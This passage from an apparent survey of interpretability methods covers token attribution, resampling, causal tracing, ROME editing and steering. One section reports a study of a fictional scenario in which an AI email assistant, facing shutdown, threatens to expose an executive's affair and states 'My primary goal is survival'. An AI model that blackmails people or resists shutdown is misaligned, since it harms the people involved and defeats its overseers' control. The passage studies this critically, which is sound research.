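Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, left the text alone and acted on the residual stream at each reasoning token:

necessity = log p(answer, full chain) − log p(answer, full chain with the token's state set to zero)

sufficiency = log p(answer, no chain but the token's state inserted) − log p(answer, no chain)

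For sufficiency, they copied the token's state into the last position of a run that contained only the question.

They tested both scores on 100 chains for competition mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5-1.5B. Keeping the most necessary tokens preserved the answer better than keeping tokens chosen at random or by position. Inserting the most sufficient states recovered more of the answer's likelihood than inserting random tokens' states or vectors of matched length. But the two rankings had a correlation of −0.07, and their top 30 per cent overlapped by 28 per cent, about what we would expect from unrelated rankings.

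By the later layers, attention has carried information from earlier tokens into each position, so a state can hold an intermediate result even if the word there is unremarkable. In one chain about a purchase, the necessity score highlighted the quantities 4, 30 and 120, while the sufficiency score also highlighted words about buying and spending. A high sufficiency score therefore reflects the information gathered at that position rather than the word's own contribution. The necessity score has the usual weaknesses of zero ablation.

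Measuring each intervention exactly would take a separate run per token, so Zhao and colleagues used first-order estimates. For necessity, the estimate at each layer is the gradient of the answer's log-probability multiplied by the token's state, which is like gradient times weight but with an activation in place of the weight. With these estimates, scoring a whole chain takes only two backward passes. Of the tokens in the estimated top 30 per cent, 72 per cent were also in the exact top 30 per cent for necessity, and 68 per cent for sufficiency.

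For compression, a weighted average of the two scores worked better than either alone. For each score, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a mixture of chains that kept between 50 and 100 per cent of their tokens. When they told the model to cut its reasoning by half, it solved 45.0 per cent of a set of mathematics problems after training with the combined score and 37.5 per cent after training with sufficiency alone. When they used the combined score to choose which half of the tokens to keep, 75 per cent of the numbers remained, which agrees with the greedy deletion study. However, we cannot tell from a high average whether a token was necessary or sufficient.

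### Noise that locates uncertainty

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, also kept the text fixed, but they disturbed every token at once. They added faint Gaussian noise to all the embeddings in the question and the response, 20 times over, and recorded the log-probability of each token in the original response. A token's score is the variance of its log-probability across the 20 runs. For small noise,

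score ≈ s² × ‖gradient‖²

where s is the standard deviation of the noise and the gradient is that of the token's log-probability with respect to all earlier embeddings.

The two studies above score the token that the researcher perturbs, whereas here the score is for the token whose probability changes. A high score means that the token is sensitive to changes in what came before it. The score does not measure whether anything later depends on that token.

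In a puzzle about players swapping positions, for example, the model wrote that Claire was now "left" midfielder when the correct word was "right". It had given "left" a probability of 0.773, which fell to 0.696 under one perturbation. A later sentence began with "At", which had a probability of only 0.252 because "After" and "Now" would have worked equally well, but noise barely changed this probability, to 0.248. Unlike a low probability, the score therefore separates doubt about the reasoning from a choice of wording.

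Wen and colleagues collected responses containing errors from three models and checked whether the first wrong step was among the highest-scoring 10 per cent of steps. This was true for 28 to 40 per cent of the responses, depending on the model and type of problem. Ranking steps by their least probable token found the first wrong step in 15 to 27 per cent, and random choice would find it in about 10 per cent. A variant that moves the embeddings in the direction that most reduces the response's probability found it in 34 to 45 per cent.

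The method misses confident mistakes, probably because tokens with high probability tend to get low scores. With two possible tokens, the slope of log p is 1 − p times the slope of their logit difference. If that difference is equally sensitive in both cases, a token with probability 0.99 scores about 500 times lower than one with probability 0.77. In one case, Qwen turned "second oldest" into "second newest", and several harmless tokens scored higher than the error. For the same reason, a correct intermediate result can have a score near zero even if the final answer depends entirely on it.

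Adding noise was also a poor way to detect invented facts in biographies. Generating several versions of a biography and comparing them worked much better. An invented date may depend very little on the preceding text, so disturbing that text doesn't reveal that the date is invented.

### Regenerating the chain from each sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) scored whole sentences by regenerating the text that followed. They used 20 chains, averaging 144 sentences, from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model's work on 10 hard mathematics problems. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote a replacement. The model often writes much the same sentence again, so from the second set they counted only continuations in which the replacement had a different meaning. The sentence's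 importance is the KL divergence between the two distributions of final answers.

For comparison, they stopped the chain before and after each sentence and forced the model to answer immediately. Sentences containing calculations changed these forced answers the most. When they used regeneration instead, the most important sentences were those that set out a plan, expressed doubt or reconsidered earlier steps.

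In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the first digit has a leading zero. In sentence 13 it decided to convert the number to decimal instead, which eventually led to the correct answer, 19. Accuracy rose sharply at that sentence when measured by regeneration, but not when measured by forcing an answer, because the model had only chosen a method and could not yet give the result.

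Bogdan and colleagues also kept the text fixed, blocked all attention to one sentence, and measured the change in the predictions for each later sentence. These effects had an average rank correlation of only 0.20 with the effects found by regeneration, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Sampling noise lowers both correlations, but some disagreement is expected because regeneration lets the later text change.

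### When the deleted content comes back

A model can also restore a deleted idea several sentences later, much as self-repair restores a deleted head's contribution. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measured this by resampling again whenever a similar sentence reappeared. They defined a sentence's *resilience* as the number of resampling rounds it survives, then recalculated importance using only the chains from which the content had disappeared completely.

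The main test was a fictional scenario in which a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. In some responses, the model threatens to expose him. Statements about survival, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling, and removing them changed the distribution of responses by a KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. Ordinary resampling had given similar scores to all kinds of sentences.

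Both results need caution. A chain that never mentions a plan to blackmail is unlikely to end in blackmail, so removing every trace of the plan partly selects for chains that don't end that way. The survival statements repeat information already in the prompt, which describes the shutdown and includes an instruction to consider what the situation means for the model's goals, so deleting them doesn't remove the motive, if there is one. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot measure internal representations and do not claim to have settled whether self-preservation plays a role.

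They also inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern. Sentences that were handwritten or borrowed from other chains barely changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. The model often ignored the handwritten and borrowed sentences, so a small effect from a handwritten edit is weak evidence that the content doesn't matter.

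### Reasoning without words

Some models reason partly in *latent tokens*. In the COCONUT method, the model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether answers depend on these states by swapping them between questions. They did the same with written chains of reasoning. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions before and after the swap, and the share of answers that changed, all in per cent.

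| Model | Accuracy, written chain | Answers changed | Accuracy, latent tokens | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8 → 43.4 | 52.8 | 60.9 → 61.0 | 17.9 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2 → 25.3 | 73.1 | 39.7 → 40.6 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 → 37.3 | 62.3 | 71.3 → 69.9 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 → 23.7 | 74.9 | 74.4 → 71.0 | 23.1 |

Targeted changes to the hidden states gave a similar result. Pushing these states towards compliance with harmful requests succeeded in 12 to 58 per cent of cases for written reasoning, compared with 0 to 10 per cent for latent tokens. Zhang and colleagues conclude that latent tokens are placeholders that contain little reasoning.

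The evidence is strong that these models hardly use the latent tokens to answer these questions, but it doesn't extend easily to latent reasoning in general. The models had learned to use latent tokens on logic puzzles, and may have been able to answer the exam questions without them. When the team reproduced the original COCONUT experiments with GPT-2, latent tokens raised accuracy on one planning task to 96.3 per cent, compared with 77.7 per cent for written chains. A swap would be most informative there, but the team did not report one. The comparison with written chains is also uneven, because a written chain often states its conclusion. Swapping it can give the model a wrong answer to copy, which is spoofing as well as a loss of information.

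### What a low score can mean

A token or sentence that can be removed without changing the answer may be unused, but other explanations are possible. The table lists the main ones and a test for each.

| Explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| The model does not use it | Remove it together with everything similar, and check that the answer still holds |
| Other text carries the same information | Remove the duplicates too, and see whether the answer now changes |
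| The answer was already settled | Regenerate from just before it, and see whether the answers already agree |
| It is one of many small influences | Remove or transplant a long stretch of the chain at once |

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) reports that the chains of leading models contain many "decorative" steps, which have minimal effect on the answer, and a few that matter. The paper describes its test as approximate and greedy, and says it may miss some causal pathways. The label "decorative" could also mislead when applied to checking steps. Checking changes nothing if the model has already found the right answer, but the same habit might catch a mistake in another chain. Bogdan and colleagues avoided scoring such steps by leaving out every sentence after the point where more than 98 per cent of continuations gave the same answer.

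Sentences that each have a small influence on a model's answer can have a large influence together. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, and selected chains of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first sentence, the first two sentences, and so on into a prompt without the hint, and had the model continue each prompt 100 times. Across 40 questions, the share of continuations giving the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. If each of 30 sentences raises that share by one percentage point, testing them one at a time would show almost no effect, although together they raise it by 30 points.

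## Whether the sensitive layers are the right ones to edit, steer or repair

The layer that matters most for a behaviour may not be the best one to change when correcting a stored fact, pushing a model's output in some direction, or repairing a weakness such as poor handling of typos. In several experiments, changing a different layer worked best, or many layers worked about equally well.

### Causal tracing

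*Causal tracing* is a form of activation patching that looks for the place where a model recalls a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced it with prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The method needs three runs:

1. *Clean run.* Give the model the prompt and save its activations at every layer and token.
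2. *Corrupted run.* Add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and let the model continue. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. *Restored run.* Add the noise again, but put back the saved clean activation at one layer and one token. The later layers then recompute their outputs.

The score of that activation is

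tracing effect = probability of "Seattle" in the restored run − probability in the corrupted run

Suppose the probability is 0.92 in the clean run and almost 0 in the corrupted run. If restoring one activation raises it to 0.4, that recovers about 43 per cent of the probability lost to the noise. This tests whether restoring the activation is sufficient to recover the output, not whether the activation is necessary for it.

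Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. MLP outputs accounted for most of the effect at that token. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention later copies these facts to the end of the prompt.

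### Rewriting a fact

To test this idea, Meng and colleagues developed an editing method, *ROME*, that changes one matrix W in one MLP. They treat the matrix as a lookup table, in which a vector k that stands for the subject retrieves a vector Wk that carries facts about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME works as follows:

1. Average k over several short texts that end with "Space Needle".
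2. Search for an output vector v that makes the model answer "Paris" while changing its general description of the subject as little as possible.
3. Change W so that k now retrieves v.

The last step uses the formula

new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C records how the inputs to this matrix vary in ordinary text. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v. If C is the identity matrix, any input at right angles to k retrieves the same vector as before.

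Because of the second step, an edit can succeed in a layer that never stored the fact. The search finds whatever vector produces "Paris" from the chosen layer, so the edit only requires later layers to respond to that vector. Suppose layer 5 adds 6 to the logit of "Seattle" and layer 9 adds nothing to either city. An edit that makes layer 9 add 10 to the logit of "Paris" changes the answer, even though layer 5 still adds 6 to "Seattle".

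### Tracing effects and successful edits

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing predicts where edits work. They took 652 facts that the 28-layer model GPT-J knew, replaced each with a false one using ROME, and repeated this at nine different layers. They measured success by

rewrite score = (new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

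where both probabilities are those of the false answer. A rise from 0.02 to 0.98 scores about 0.98.

The correlation between a fact's tracing effect at layer 6 and its rewrite score there was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. It should be positive if tracing finds the right place to edit. The next table gives R², the share of the variation in rewrite scores that each predictor explained across all layers.

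| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. Scores varied so little within most layers that no other measure could have predicted much. The high R² for the choice of layer probably comes mainly from the failures at the last layer.

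Hase and colleagues found the same result across four editing methods, not just ROME, and five goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation. That left 41.5 per cent unexplained, but adding the tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more.

The clearest link appeared in *fact forcing*, a variant designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit has to make the model give the true answer even when noise has corrupted the subject. With fine-tuning as the editing method, the tracing effect explained an extra 3 per cent of the variation, compared with about 1.5 per cent in the other experiments. Even then, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

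Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where the model carries a fact while processing a prompt, whereas editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so. They still consider tracing useful because it drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Their experiments cover short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

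A successful edit is also weak evidence that the behaviour was located in the edited component. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) describes a search for the best intervention on each of 24 randomly chosen attention heads to make a model more truthful. For five of the heads, editing that head alone worked about as well as editing 16 heads together. None of the five had high *probing accuracy*, meaning that a simple classifier could not reliably tell true statements from false ones from the head's activations.

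### How the corruption changes the trace

Tracing results also depend on how the researcher corrupts the subject. Zhang and Nanda compared adding Gaussian noise with replacing the subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". GPT-2 XL's MLPs had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible with replacement. Across the settings they tried, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

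Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise does more than remove information. In the name task from *Interpretability in the Wild*, the heads that copy the answer normally give 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. After noise, they split their attention between the correct name (0.26) and the repeated one (0.21). Restoring the heads that steer this attention recovered the full logit difference between the two names after a replacement, but only about half of it after noise. So noise seems to disrupt the mechanism itself, and a trace then partly measures how well the model recovers from unfamiliar activations. Zhang and Nanda don't dismiss the results with noise as illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave the sharper peak.

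Restoring several neighbouring layers together, as researchers often do in tracing, exaggerates the peak too. With noise, the joint effect of five layers was 1.75 times the sum of their separate effects. The layers may perform a step together, or restoring them all may keep corrupted information from passing between them. Either way, the peak reflects the group's combined effect and does not identify one layer to edit. Hase and colleagues also used noise and groups of five layers, but they found the same lack of a relationship with other group sizes and when they zeroed activations instead of restoring them.

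### Cases where the trace was a good guide

Other studies report that tracing did help. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that edits were better and more specific at layers and word positions with larger tracing effects. In the model's speech encoder, for example, the first word of the subject had a larger tracing effect, and edits anchored there did best. This comparison averages over many facts, while Hase and colleagues asked whether a particular fact's trace predicts how well that fact can be edited. Tracing could roughly identify the right region to edit and still fail for individual facts.

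How good the traced layers look also depends on which layers they are compared with. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared them with the last three layers of Gemma3. Edits to the traced layers succeeded 95.22 per cent of the time, against 94.77 per cent for the last three. They scored higher on one measure of how well edits generalised (75.01 against 70.90), but lower on one measure of whether edits left other knowledge unchanged (17.43 against 19.83). The final layers are also a weak baseline, given how badly ROME did at the end of GPT-J.

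It may be unnecessary to find a separate layer for each fact. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that most facts share the same best layer for editing. Existing methods often miss this layer, according to the paper, which proposes a gradient-based score to find it without trying every edit. This fits the GPT-J results, where the choice of layer mattered far more than the trace.

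The evidence is also mixed for *steering*, which adds a vector to the activations and leaves the weights unchanged. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that the layers where patching best restored simple skills, such as forming a plural, overlapped substantially with the best layers for steering. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) compared steering with probing in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and found that the layers where a probe detected emotions most accurately differed from those where steering changed them most. Steering had its largest effect at layers 17, 18 and 20 for anger, joy and sadness. Patching and steering both test how changing the activations affects the output, whereas a probe can detect information that the model never uses, so patching may agree with steering more often than probing does.

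### Typing errors

Labiosa and colleagues, who separated three senses in which a layer can be responsible for failures on misspelt questions, measured them as follows:

- *Movement* is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the layer's average activations on the correct and misspelt versions.
- *Restoration* is the share of failed questions that the model gets right once the researchers copy in the layer's clean activations.
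- *Repair* is the change in accuracy after training a small LoRA adapter on a window of about five layers.

Copying in the clean activations at all layers together should fix nearly every failure, so this served as a check on the patching. Only two of the five main models, Phi-3.5 (100 per cent) and Llama-3-8B (90 per cent), passed the 80 per cent threshold. In these two, the layers that typos moved most tended to be those where restoring the clean activations helped least, with rank correlations between movement and restoration of −0.88 and −0.72.

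The negative correlation is easy to understand in Llama-3, where the disturbance grows with depth but restoration works best in the first nine layers, before the error has spread. It is harder to explain in Phi-3.5, where activations move a lot in the early layers and restoration also works best there. The correlation in Phi-3.5 can be strongly negative only if that early movement is confined to very few layers.

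Neighbouring layers also behave so similarly that Labiosa and colleagues estimate an effective sample of only three to five independent layers per model. Any two scores would show a large negative correlation if one rose with depth and the other fell. The patching scores come from 50 questions for Phi-3.5 and 100 for Llama-3. The disagreement between the scores is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

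The adapters provide a separate test. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on misspelt school mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B failed the patching check, but this doesn't affect its adapter results.

| Model | Layers 0–4 | Layers 5–9 | Worst window | Deepest window | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | −1.4 | −0.9 | −5.3 (layers 10–14) | +0.2 | −8.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | −2.5 | −6.4 | −6.4 (layers 5–9) | +1.1 | −9.9 |
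| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.6 | −4.0 | −7.8 (layers 8–11) | +0.3 | −13.6 |

Labiosa and colleagues' table supports only a weaker version of their conclusion that the layers their diagnostics point to are the worst places for an adapter. In Phi-3.5, restoration worked best in layers 1 to 8, and adapters there did less harm than adapters in layers 10 to 14. The deepest window was the safest choice in all three models, although its benefit was close to zero in two of them.

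Patching inserts the exact clean activation for one question, whereas an adapter has to learn a single correction and apply it to every input, including correctly spelt ones. An adapter in an early layer also changes what every later layer receives. Labiosa and colleagues measured this on clean questions and found the largest total disturbance when the adapter was in the earliest layers. The parts of a network where changes have large effects can be bad places to train, as was also true of training the largest weights alone.

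Their study also shows that a limit on answer length can reverse a result. In an earlier version, the test cut off the model's answers after 100 tokens, and one adapter appeared to raise accuracy by 7.3 points. When the model had room to finish the calculation, the same adapter lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

### Components that react to wording

A component can react strongly to the wording of a question and still contribute little to the answer. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added one irrelevant word, such as "please", "banana" or an insult, to the end of each question. They replaced the MLPs of three small language models with *transcoders*, networks that imitate an MLP using a small number of more interpretable features, and estimated each feature's influence on the answer.

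They used *core* for the quarter of features whose activations varied least across the added words, and *variant* for the quarter that varied most. The table gives each group's average influence on a set of science questions.

| Features | Original question | With a highly toxic word added |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 3.40 | 2.58 |
| Variant | 0.86 | 1.46 |

The stable features had about four times as much influence on the original questions as the features that reacted to wording, and they remained more influential after the insult. Choosing features by their sensitivity to wording would therefore miss the ones that contribute most.

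The idea that added words divert computation from core to variant features is less certain. Shimgekar and colleagues sorted the features by how much their activations varied, so large changes in the variant group's activations are unsurprising. The changes in influence are better evidence, but on MMLU exam questions, the variant features lost influence when random or mildly toxic words were added. Many variant features may simply detect the added word. The researchers didn't remove or suppress either group, so the study doesn't show that intervening on the variant features would make the model more reliable.

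Which perturbation has the larger effect also depends on the measure. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) perturbed text given to GPT-2 at a rate of 30 per cent. Keyboard typos changed the generated text more than random tokens did, but random tokens raised the loss more, from 3.9 to 8.6, compared with 7.2 for typos.

### Steering away from a wrong sign

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) examines sign errors, in which a model writes a plus instead of a minus, or the reverse, but does the rest of the calculation correctly. It studies these errors in five models on two tasks, 4 × 4 determinants and integration by parts.

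They replayed each solution up to the sign and converted the residual stream at every layer into logits for plus and minus. In 70 to 100 per cent of the errors they could locate, depending on the model and task, the written sign's lead over the other sign peaked in the last quarter of the network. They then subtracted a vector representing "minus" at a few late layers and checked whether a wrongly written minus became a plus. On held-out cases, this worked between 4 and 93 per cent of the time, with the highest figure based on 13 successes in 14 cases.

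The table adds the cases they used to design the experiment, which makes the samples larger.

| Model | Determinant errors that peaked late (%) | Determinant errors flipped (%) | Integration errors flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72 | 39 | 54 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80 | 28 | 37 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94 | 35 | 81 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95 | 34 | 76 |
| Phi-4-14B | 97 | 3 | 4 |

A random vector of the same size flipped only 1 of 923 cases, so the effect is specific to the direction. But the direction represents the minus sign rather than the mistake. In Llama, the same intervention also broke 95 per cent of correct minus signs in determinants and left all 72 correct plus signs unchanged.

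Phi-4 had the most consistently late peaks and was the hardest to steer. Before any intervention, the wrong sign led by a median of 17.8 logits in determinants, or odds of more than 50 million to one. Typical leads in Gemma, Llama and Qwen were between about 5.5 and 7.5 logits. Steering cut the wrong sign's leads in Phi-4 to roughly 0.58 times their original size, so a lead of 17.8 fell to about 10 and the model still wrote a minus.

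Phi-4 also spreads the decision over about 15 MLPs. The two layers that Agarwal and colleagues steered contributed only 19 per cent of the MLPs' total push towards the wrong sign. Mean ablation of all 15 lowered the lead by just 1.34 logits. Setting the steering strength for each case from its measured response flipped 5 of 10 determinant errors. The direction therefore does affect Phi-4's answer, but changing the answer takes much stronger steering.

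Agarwal and colleagues also suggest that the type of layer predicts steerability. Some layers are *stamps*, which push towards the minus sign regardless of what the model is about to write, while others are *amplifiers*, which strengthen whichever sign is already in the lead. They expect stamps to be easier to steer. Their results don't fit this well, since Llama has the clearest amplifiers and flips often, while Qwen has the clearest stamps and flips less than any model except Phi-4. The size of the lead and the number of layers contributing to the choice of sign better explain how little Phi-4 flips.

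The study shows that knowing the rough location of a decision isn't enough to predict whether steering will work. It is less informative about more precise localisation methods. Nearly every model peaked late on both tasks, so the location scores varied too little to distinguish the models.

### Trying a weak intervention first

Another way to choose where to intervene is to make a small change and measure the response. Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predictive Memory Localization* with 3,000 questions in Qwen3-1.7B and a subset of 500 in three models. For each question, they built a direction from activations on statements with the right and wrong answers and added it to the residual stream at several strengths.

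An intervention counted as effective if it moved the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities further than 95 per cent of random directions did. It counted as *clean* if it also did no comparable damage to closely related questions or to general knowledge. The researchers then tried to predict the results at strengths of 0.25 and 0.5, with and without the results of a trial at 0.1.

The table gives the *AUROC* for Qwen3-1.7B on the 500-question subset. AUROC is the chance that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. "Static localisation" means measuring the activations without intervening on them, for example measuring how well they separate the two answers.

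| Outcome at higher strength | Basic information only | With static localisation | With the weak trial as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Effective and clean | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Damages related knowledge | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Damages general knowledge | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.82 |

Static localisation added almost nothing to the predictions, while the weak trial improved them for every outcome. The full predictor's average AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.83 in the three models.

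This advantage is partly built in, because the trial is the same intervention at a lower strength. If the response were exactly linear, the effect at 0.5 would be five times the effect at 0.1. The method could fail where a model's output barely changes under small interventions but changes a lot under large ones, as on an activation plateau. It could also overestimate the effect of a strong intervention. In Phi-4, strong steering reduced the wrong sign's lead by only about half to two-thirds of the amount predicted by linear extrapolation from weaker steering.

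Testing an intervention first can still prevent damage. Jing and colleagues used the predictions to decide, for each of 100 questions, how strongly to intervene or whether to leave the model unchanged. When the aim was to suppress an answer, this reduced the share of cases with damage to related knowledge from 6.0 per cent, with one fixed strength, to 1.8 per cent. The method needed fewer than three measurements per case on average, compared with 26 for a full scan.

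The directions themselves were only modestly effective. At layer 7 of Qwen3-1.7B, the best type of direction passed the threshold in 13.1 per cent of cases, against 9.5 per cent for random directions, which were isotropic and therefore a lenient baseline. Shifts in log-probability also didn't reliably correct wrong answers when the model wrote freely. The trials predicted the results of ROME edits only weakly, so anyone planning to change the weights would need to test a weight edit directly.
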